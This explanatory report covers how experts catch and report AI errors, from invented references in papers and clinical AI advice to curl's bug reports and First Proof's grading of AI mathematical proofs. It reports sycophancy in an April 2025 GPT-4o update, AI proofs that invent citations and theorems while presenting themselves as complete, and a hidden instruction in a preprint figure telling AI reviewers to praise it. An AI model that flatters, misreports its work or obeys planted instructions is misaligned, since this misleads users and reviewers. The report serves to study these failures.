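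The audits also cannot measure how many invented references authors caught on their own. Topaz and colleagues cite estimates that models invent 30% to 69% of the references they produce on biomedical subjects. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found signs of AI-assisted writing in 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025. If most authors who used AI had asked it for references and kept them all, far more than one paper in 277 would contain an invented reference. These authors must usually have used AI only for the prose, or checked the references it gave them.

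Experience seems to help authors catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv preprints with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than comparable authors. In PubMed Central the gap was 27%. Newcomers may know the literature less well and so miss a reference that doesn't belong, but they may also use AI more.

### What reviewers are asked to check

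Reviewers can fairly reply that nobody asked them to look up references. At two minutes each, checking the 51 references in a typical paper would add an hour and 42 minutes to the time spent judging the study itself. Topaz and colleagues cite older evidence that about one reference in four in medical journals contains some error, which they take as confirmation that checking references is not a standard part of peer review.

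An invented reference in a published paper mostly shows that reviewers did not check it, and is little evidence of whether they would recognise a bad experiment. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from those that only give background.

The reply works less well for review articles, which summarise other studies. The cited studies are their evidence, so a reviewer who takes them on trust leaves much of the paper unchecked. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, a type of article physicians use when they write treatment guidelines.

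Specialists can also notice an invented reference the way Rudge did, by knowing who works on what. In a 2025 paper on techniques for urinary diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were invented, attributed to real urologists and dated 2023 or 2024. A surgeon who followed the field might have wondered why so much recent work was unfamiliar. However, the titles fitted the subject closely, and a reviewer could easily assume that a colleague had published something the reviewer had not yet read.

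Reviewers at AI conferences have also missed invented citations, though they should know how often models invent sources. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found over 100 invented citations in published papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

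Three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* wrote an editorial on academic freedom in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher retracted the editorial in November 2026.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring how often journals detect invented references. They traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The other 15% or so disappeared, but some of them probably did so because an author cut a passage or updated the list for other reasons. The comparison leaves out rejected manuscripts, so reviewers may have kept out other invented references by rejecting the papers that contained them.

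### Letting software look up the references

A librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in one article on bowel surgery did not exist. Badalova and Mayr found that current tools for checking references raise many false alarms, even though looking up references takes no medical training and so seems an obvious job for software. They tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong identifiers to works nobody could find.

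| Tool | Problem references detected | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

If a journal ran RefChecker on 10,000 references and 27 were invented, the share that Zhao and colleagues estimate, the tool would at these rates flag about 26 of the invented references and more than 5,000 sound ones. The tools failed partly because they misread references in PDF files, so a journal that received reference lists in a structured form should get better results. Topaz and colleagues avoided most false alarms by checking only references with an identifier, but this probably caused them to miss many invented references.

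The databases are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works themselves. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A careful author who searches for an invented title may find it listed, much as lawyers could briefly find the invented *Varghese* opinion in Westlaw.

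### Errors in methods and results

A database can usually show whether a cited paper exists, but no database lists what a laboratory's instruments recorded. Zhao and colleagues think that real citations that don't support the claim are more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Hosseini likewise calls invented references the "tip of the iceberg", though neither Zhao and colleagues nor Hosseini gives a count of the less visible errors.

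The evidence on AI errors in the scientific content of papers is mostly single cases and suspicious patterns. One case is "basilar ganglia", a phrase that appeared in a result Google presented as a success. James Heathers, who investigates faulty research, found the same few oddities in about 200 papers about patient data. Several mentioned "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes", a phrase that laboratories don't normally use, and some misspelt the mathematician Kolmogorov's name in the same way. Rock-Torcivia writes that Heathers suspects a paper mill of selling variants of one paper. That would be more serious than an AI slip, because the data might be fictitious too, but it would not establish that AI introduced the errors.

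Heathers could see the pattern because he compared papers. A reviewer who received one of the 200 would have seen an odd phrase and perhaps assumed the author was writing in a second language.

Some reviewers may not read a manuscript closely enough to notice its errors. Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found an instruction hidden in a figure of a preprint, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It told any AI system to give the paper a good review. According to Retraction Watch, the author evidently expected that a reviewer might give the manuscript to a chatbot. A journal had published the paper, and the journal's publisher has since retracted it.

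A specialist can sometimes find a fault in a study's results just by reading the paper. Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern, who studies how people hand mental work to technology, read a 2026 paper on how AI affects people's confidence at work. The description of how the author had collected data online puzzled her. She then noticed that the lengths of the bars in a chart did not match the numbers on their labels. The journal's reviewers had passed the chart, and the American Psychological Association had promoted the study in a press release. Grinschgl and two colleagues raised further problems, and the journal retracted the paper after its author refused to share the data. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell whether AI, carelessness or something else caused the mismatch.

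## How often experts report the errors they catch

Grinschgl and her colleagues pursued the faulty chart until the journal retracted the paper. Most experts who find a mistake in an AI answer just fix it or work around it. A programmer corrects the line, a physician deletes the sentence, and a lawyer rewords the question or goes back to the usual database. This protects their own work, but the developer may learn nothing, and the next user can get the same wrong answer.

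Sixteen primary care clinics in Kenya used a language model built into their patient records between July and September 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these records and found harmful AI recommendations in 115. The final records included 67 of these recommendations, and clinicians had left out the other 48, or 42%. Some clinicians may have recognised the danger, while others may have ignored the advice altogether. The finished note looks the same either way, and only the panel's review showed how often the model had given harmful advice.

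### Where a report can go

An expert who does want to report an error has several routes, which lead to different people.

| Route | Who reads it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint typed into the chat | Nobody, unless the developer later analyses conversations | The user may think the complaint has reached someone |
| Thumbs-down button | The developer, often only as part of a total | A click does not explain the error |
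| Employer's incident system | Safety and quality staff | They usually cannot change the model |
| IT department or vendor | Support staff | The vendor may have bought the model from another company |
| Regulator or safety organisation | Analysts who compare reports from many places | They need to know which AI system was involved |
| Public post | Anyone, including journalists | Success depends on attracting attention |

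The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain serious events, but individual physicians report voluntarily. A general chatbot is usually not a regulated medical device, so a physician who gets a wrong dose from one may not think to report it there. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that the patient safety organisation ECRI has opened its own reporting network to AI errors and near misses. But hospitals often have no consistent way to link an event to a specific AI system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

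Reporting an error publicly can work when reporting it privately doesn't. Google added a caption about the "basilar ganglia" error only after Moore objected in public.

### How rarely users press the button

Some of the best figures on experts come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 professional developers using Google's internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%.

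This is not yet a reporting rate, because most exchanges contain no error to report. It is better to compare the clicks with the number of times developers were dissatisfied, which Nam and colleagues estimated by using a language model to classify the tone of each developer's next message. About 7% of all messages were negative, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" That is roughly 2,500 signs of dissatisfaction. Even if every click had been a complaint, the clicks would equal only 8% of that number.

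Many of the clicks were probably praise. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), about three quarters of the ratings of Anthropic's Claude from October and November 2024 were thumbs-up. If the Google developers' clicks had the same mix, about 50 were complaints, or 2% of the signs of dissatisfaction. Both percentages are rough. A programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer and, as Nam and colleagues point out, satisfied with a subtly incorrect one.

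The public may use the dislike button even less. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 40,000 conversations between consenting users and a large Chinese AI assistant. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button, 386 complaints or dismissals in words, 15,110 repeated or rephrased questions, and 756 cases in which users moved on too quickly to have read the answer. The clicks make up 0.4% of all these possible signs of dissatisfaction, but 14% if only the clicks, complaints and dismissals count. The lower figure probably understates how often dissatisfied users click, since someone who repeats a question may just want another version of the answer.

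How often people report errors also depends on the product. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of the replies from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). People who try a research demo are presumably more willing to rate it. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that paid reviewers disagreed with 21% of the dislikes.

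Users express more of their objections in the chat itself, where developers see them only if they search the logs. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on what counts as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) puts the share at 12.8% of conversations in which the user wrote more than once. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which uses a broader definition, found feedback in 45% to 49% of such conversations.

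### What physicians report

Nobody seems to know how often physicians report the AI errors they notice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of such systems in use. Three reported errors or malfunctions, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI's recommendations.

Two other counts suggest that physicians report little. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. The physicians had a survey for recording the scribe's errors but evaluated only 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. That percentage doesn't show what share of errors they reported, and the pilot may not have needed every note evaluated. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that a Canadian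 organisation that gives legal support to about 95% of the country's practising physicians received 46 calls about AI in two years. The callers wanted advice, and many may have had no error to report.

Research on older hospital software provides a better denominator, because it counts physicians who experienced a problem whether or not they reported it. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* surveyed Swiss physicians, 398 of whom had experienced a safety incident involving electronic patient records in the previous four weeks. About 41% told colleagues, 32% used an incident reporting system, and 26% told the IT department or the vendor. Half used no formal channel, and 18% told nobody. Physicians remembered these incidents as threats to safety, so they probably report ordinary mistakes less often.

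Drug safety has a much longer record of voluntary reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected studies that estimated what share of harmful reactions never reached the reporting systems. The median estimate was 94%.

Experts might report AI errors more or less often than physicians report drug reactions. The 94% of reactions that went unreported includes some that no physician recognised, so physicians must have reported more than 6% of the ones they did recognise. Reporting a drug reaction means filling in a form, whereas a thumbs-down takes one click. But a drug reaction has already harmed a patient, while an AI error that a physician corrects in time has harmed nobody and may not seem worth reporting. AI developers can often search records of conversations without waiting for a report, but a drug company cannot look back at what happened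 to each patient in this way.

### How many reports these rates would produce

Multiplying the reporting rates by detection rates from earlier experiments gives a rough estimate of how many reports experts would make if they saw 10,000 wrong answers. The average physician in the message simulation caught a third of the faulty drafts, and the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study caught about 70% of the faulty programs before the model's extra training.

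| Assumed reporting rate | Reports if experts notice 33% | Reports if experts notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, from dislikes of the Chinese assistant | 13 | 28 |
| 2%, from Google developers if a quarter of their clicks were complaints | 67 | 140 |
| 8%, from Google developers if all their clicks were complaints | 267 | 560 |
| 25.6%, from Swiss physicians who told IT or the vendor | 853 | 1,792 |

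The result ranges from 13 reports to about 1,800. Most of the spread comes from the reporting rate, which varies by a factor of 64, while the detection rate about doubles. The lowest reporting rate comes from the general public and the highest from physicians recalling safety incidents with software that was not AI. The rate for experts using AI probably lies between these two, and the Google figures seem the closest match.

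These figures assume that an expert sees every wrong answer. If only 5% of them reach an expert, as in the invented example at the start, 10,000 wrong answers produce between 0.7 and 90 reports. The chance that a fault behind 1,000 of those answers produces at least one report could be anywhere from 6% to nearly 100%.

The share of reports that lead to a correction is even less clear. Publishers had corrected or retracted 1.6% of the papers with invented references, though people may not have reported the rest. If developers acted on 1.6% of reports, 90 reports would lead to one or two corrections.

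### Why experts keep errors to themselves

To write a useful report, an expert has to copy the question and the answer, explain what is wrong and perhaps find a source, even though the error is no longer a problem for them. Nam and colleagues attribute the sparse feedback to programmers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

Physicians may also fear the consequences of reporting an error. The American Medical Association's 2026 *Physician AI Sentiment Report* lists clear rules on liability for errors among physicians' top regulatory priorities. A physician who reports a wrong dose in an AI draft creates a record that she used the tool and, if she had already sent the message, that she missed the mistake. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, diagnostic errors are especially hard to learn about through voluntary reports because people often still attribute them to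 the individual physician's skill or intellect.

People who see no result have little reason to report again. Hong and colleagues sampled 2,000 complaints that users had typed to the assistant and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint.

It can also be hard to tell whose mistake it was. The user may have asked an ambiguous question or left out an important fact, or a hospital's AI system may have received the wrong data from the patient's record. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. An expert is better able to verify the answer, but may know no more than anyone else about why the system got it wrong.

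### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sometimes experts report a problem to the right people, who go ahead anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

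Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new version in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that one updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The model did well in most of the automated evaluations, but none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

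The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the update partly to get it. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal, and the A/B tests also relied partly on those ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from early usage and user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

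OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI made these promises a week after the launch, so it could not yet show that the changes work.

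The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not say how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they object to half of all updates, giving them a veto would block many good ones. The case also somewhat supports learning from wide deployment, since the company recognised within days what its tests had missed. However, lay users notice sycophancy far more easily than a subtle error.

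### Too many reports at curl

A developer that persuaded far more people to report errors could receive more reports than it can read. This happened to curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its reports are about security holes in its own code, not errors in AI answers, but a few experts have to judge them all.

Daniel Stenberg leads the team that maintains curl, which used to run a bug bounty that paid people for finding real vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that in earlier years somewhat more than 15% of submissions were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist, each of which could take a long time to disprove.

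LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a form asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

The slop then largely disappeared, but the workload did not. In March curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for security reports, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that nearly every report now involves AI and that most are very good. The share of real vulnerabilities recovered to 15% or 16%. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison quotes, which was four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. For every 100 reports in 2024, that gives roughly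 these numbers:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 225 | 450 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 15 | Under 11 | About 70 |
| Other reports | 85 | Over 210 | About 380 |

About half of the other reports in 2026 pointed to ordinary bugs, so they had some value. Good reports also take more work than bad ones after they are read, because the team has to fix each vulnerability, test the fix and publish an advisory. Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time in his life.

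The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) summed up the result as "fine", though he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that when the reports kept coming in the autumn, the team moved the less serious ones to its public issue tracker from 26 October. The team hopes that outsiders will help assess them, though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the holes.

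In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which she had found with an AI-assisted scanner. Her report was easy to act on because it included everything needed to reproduce the problem. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

An expert reporting a wrong AI answer could likewise include the exact prompt, the answer and a source that contradicts it. Confirming the error might still be harder than at curl, since a language model can answer the same question correctly the next time.

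### Ways to get more from experts

AI developers can learn from what experts already do, without asking them to report errors. The tone of the Google developers' messages gave a signal about 13 times as often as the button did. The Dartmouth study of adapted drafts suggests that edits can help too. But a physician may delete a sentence because it is false or because it is too long, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls user feedback a noisy signal for training. Many complaints are also missed when software is used to detect them. When Hong and colleagues tested how well 26 models could predict users' reactions, the most accurate one recognised only 61.5% of the bad exchanges. A model they trained for the task recognised 72.4%.

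Better interfaces may encourage more explicit feedback. Sharma and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT with six aids for giving feedback, and 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than with the ordinary version. The trial was short, and busy professionals might ignore the aids after a few weeks.

Paid panels can find errors that nobody reported. The Kenyan panel identified 67 harmful recommendations in final records. Because it reviewed good records as well as bad ones, it could also estimate how common such recommendations were. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,469 records would take about 245 hours. A panel should also check facts instead of giving general ratings. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with AI answers did not correlate with citation quality.

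Another remedy is a protected channel through which people can report flaws without fear of punishment. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from medicine. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes a hospital service that gave physicians reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress reports, after which they reported more suspected diagnostic errors. This tested encouragement and feedback, not legal protection. The result fits an earlier finding, cited by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, that professionals' knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to under-reporting. Opening a channel may achieve little if physicians don't know what to report or doubt that reporting matters.

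Governments could also make reporting compulsory. Several European countries require physicians to report adverse drug reactions, but many reactions there still go unreported. The duty is hard to enforce when a physician corrects an error without reporting it, because she leaves no record of the error. A duty on developers should be easier to enforce, since an inspector can compare the complaints a developer received with those it passed on.

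People also need time to fulfil a duty to respond. Stenberg's curl team took July off even though it had been reminded that the rules for organisations that register vulnerabilities require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours.

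## Mathematicians grading AI proofs in the First Proof tests

Most of the experts in the earlier cases checked AI output in the middle of other work. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gave its experts better conditions. For a test in June 2026, it recruited specialists for each problem, gave them modest research funding, and set aside two days for them to grade proofs together. The specialists knew AI systems had written the proofs. Because more than half of the proofs failed, they were unlikely to grow careless, as people do when errors are rare. Proofs also suit this kind of checking because all the evidence is in the proof itself or in the works it cites.

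### A first batch without grades

The project began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already proved the answers but had not made the proofs public, so no AI system could have learned them from its training data. They kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February.

Anyone could take part with any AI system, and nobody verified how much of the work people had done themselves. Participants discussed the solutions in an online forum. This round had no funding or formal grading, and some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The organisers had tried the problems on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Both confidently produced proofs for all ten, but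 only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

OpenAI shared ten proofs by an unreleased model on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six had a high chance of being correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 20 February, reduced that number to five. OpenAI had publicly backed its proof for problem 2 after consulting experts, but now believed it was wrong because of the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by outsiders. OpenAI does not say whether the experts it first consulted had read that proof closely.

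### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The organisers graded the next batch formally and described it in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They again chose ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. A specialist checked each human proof. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help.

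One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used directly. The other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls AI models many times to divide up a problem and check the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The systems produced 39 solutions. ProofCouncil had no answer to problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers recruited three referees for each problem, 30 in all, from names the problem's authors had suggested. Two or three referees read each solution. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide which system had written it. The editors then used the referees' recommendations to give each solution one of four verdicts.

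| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that an author could readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly salvage | 19 |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field repairing the error. The revision was minor if the referee was so confident of the repair that nobody would need to review it, and major otherwise. This rule classifies errors by whether the expert's work is finished, which a physician or programmer also needs to know about a faulty draft.

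The first two verdicts counted as passes. A correct and comprehensible proof always passed, even if its writing or citations were bad, so a pass did not mean a journal would publish it. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 adapted a paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and kept his labels without citing him. Its verdict was minor revisions, although the editors thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately if a person had submitted it.

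| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
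| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six, and the organisers thought it might well have solved problem 6 too, which is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven". Momus produced only one, but its team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run.

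Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems, material absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries of the referee reports show what each referee recommended for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 of these, or about 92%. If two referees had picked verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the editors' final verdicts, they would have agreed 35% of the time.

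The summaries of the other 15 solutions do not give each referee's recommendation. If the referees differed on all of them, the disagreement rate would be 44%. It is probably much lower, because 12 of the 15 come from three problems whose summaries never list separate recommendations. All the referees found the mathematics correct and complete in two of the remaining three solutions, both for problem 6. First Proof has published the full reports, so anyone can work out the exact rate.

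Neither of the two known disagreements affected whether a solution passed. One referee of ProofCouncil's proof for problem 1 called it essentially flawless, and the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand.

The other disagreement, over ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, took more work to resolve. The proof depended on a claim that it presented as a known result, but one of the works it cited proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. They thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they had only some ideas for proving it. The editors rejected the solution.

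*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) later used the referee reports to test AI proof checkers. It excluded one of the four AI systems and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, resulting in a set of 16 proofs containing 24 errors. Because a whole system was excluded, the drop from 39 to 16 does not show how often the referees disagreed.

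The referees' agreement is encouraging, but they were not fully independent. They worked at the same meeting and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, although the organisers told them to make their own judgments. Their agreement also doesn't show what share of errors they caught, because nobody planted errors and a proof would still have looked correct if every referee had missed its mistake.

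### A wrong proof of problem 5

ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 shows the kind of error that the referees caught. The problem concerns a quantity that spreads like heat along a rod while random noise disturbs it, with an extra push wherever the quantity is zero. The question is whether such a system can have more than one invariant measure, a statistical pattern that stays the same once the system has settled into it. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that such a system can't.

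ChatGPT presented its proof as complete. The first part correctly showed that one such pattern exists, although other mathematicians had already published this result and ChatGPT should have cited them. The second part had to rule out any other pattern. This required a certain property to hold from every starting state of the system, and ChatGPT cited a published result as proof that it does. But that result establishes the property only from *almost* every starting state, which in mathematics allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.

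A simple invented system shows why those exceptions matter. Its state is a number between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0, it stays there forever. From any other number, it jumps to a new random number, with every number equally likely. It has no chance of landing on exactly 0, so from almost every starting point it keeps jumping randomly forever. Random jumping is one unchanging pattern, and staying at 0 is another. Anyone who replaced "almost every" with "every" would wrongly conclude that random jumping is the only one.

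All three referees recommended rejecting the proof. The editors wrote that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The proof calls the property the "key point", so a reader would know where to look, but it supports the property with a citation instead of an argument. To see the problem, the reader would have to know the cited result or look it up, and then notice the missing "almost".

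ProofCouncil used the same underlying model and also relied on a property of this kind, but proved it with a detailed estimate. All three referees rated its solution, which differed from the human proof, essentially flawless. The solution cost $313 to produce, compared with $11 for ChatGPT's.

### Routine steps in detail, the hardest step in a phrase

The referees noticed that in many solutions the AI systems worked through routine steps meticulously but skipped over the hardest one, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". The systems also cited papers for results that the papers do not contain.

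The UCLA system's solution to problem 9 included a needless explanation that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was generally clear, but it covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph cited several important works in the field, none of them relevant to the claim.

The most extreme fabrication was in ChatGPT's solution to problem 4. It attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains nothing like it. The invented theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. In problem 3, ChatGPT cited two results from sources that do not state them. A slightly weaker version of one of these results would settle a form of an unproved conjecture.

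This pattern misleads hurried readers because the parts they can check quickly are correct. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and one is wrong. A reader who checks ten at random has a 20% chance of including the wrong step. But a hurried reader will probably choose the ten easiest, which are the steps the AI system handled best. Each correct step makes the proof look more careful. When the reader reaches the hard step, the word "standard" suggests that any specialist would accept it, and a citation suggests that someone else has already checked it.

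It would be better to check the hardest step first and read the routine ones only if it holds, but that takes someone who knows which step is hardest. A lay user would have trouble telling it from the other 49 and would probably be reassured by the proof's detail.

In at least five of the 19 rejected solutions, the AI system wrote that the proof was partial or incomplete, so the gaps took far less time to find. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4 clearly stated that it did not prove the main result, and the referees found real progress in it.

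### Penalties for wrong proofs in the third batch

In the third batch, the organisers set up the scoring so that an AI system could do better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong solution. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October 2026, and First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. The reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero.

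If every correct proof scored 1 and every wrong one −1, a system that had probability *p* of being right would expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

for each proof it submitted. It would therefore gain by submitting only proofs that were more likely right than wrong. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, connect the scoring rule with the burden that wrong proofs place on the people who read them.

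First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. Siege, from Anthropic, was the only one that held any solutions back.

| System | Main models | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Under the simplified scoring, Siege would finish with 1 point and MerLean with −2, although MerLean solved one more problem. Siege also gave the referees five fewer proofs to check. But they did not accept two of the proofs it submitted, so its own judgment could not replace theirs.

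Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The results suggest considerable progress since June, when ProofCouncil received passing grades on six problems and ChatGPT on five. But the problems and the scoring had changed, and Jiang and colleagues, some of whom built the UCLA system, advise against pooling the two batches.

According to First Proof, the leading systems cited earlier work substantially better than before, but the reviewers still found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions also received negative average scores for exposition, so even a correct proof could be hard to read.

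About half of the submissions from the five systems were wrong, so the reviewers could expect errors. Someone who read only ProofCouncil's solutions would have seen one failure in ten and might have found it harder to stay suspicious.

### What expert refereeing costs

The size of the meetings gives a rough upper limit on the time spent grading. If 30 referees each worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 solutions in June and 11 for each of the 45 in October. This estimate excludes travel, the editors' work, and the earlier checks of the human proofs.

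ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 39 minutes per problem in June, and its ten solutions cost $117 in total. Referees spending 12 hours on each solution would have had to work for about a dollar an hour to match that price. The harnesses cost more, at $354 per solution for ProofCouncil ($3,186 for nine) and $480 for UCLA ($4,799 for ten). Even at UCLA's price, a referee spending 12 hours on a solution would earn only $40 an hour.

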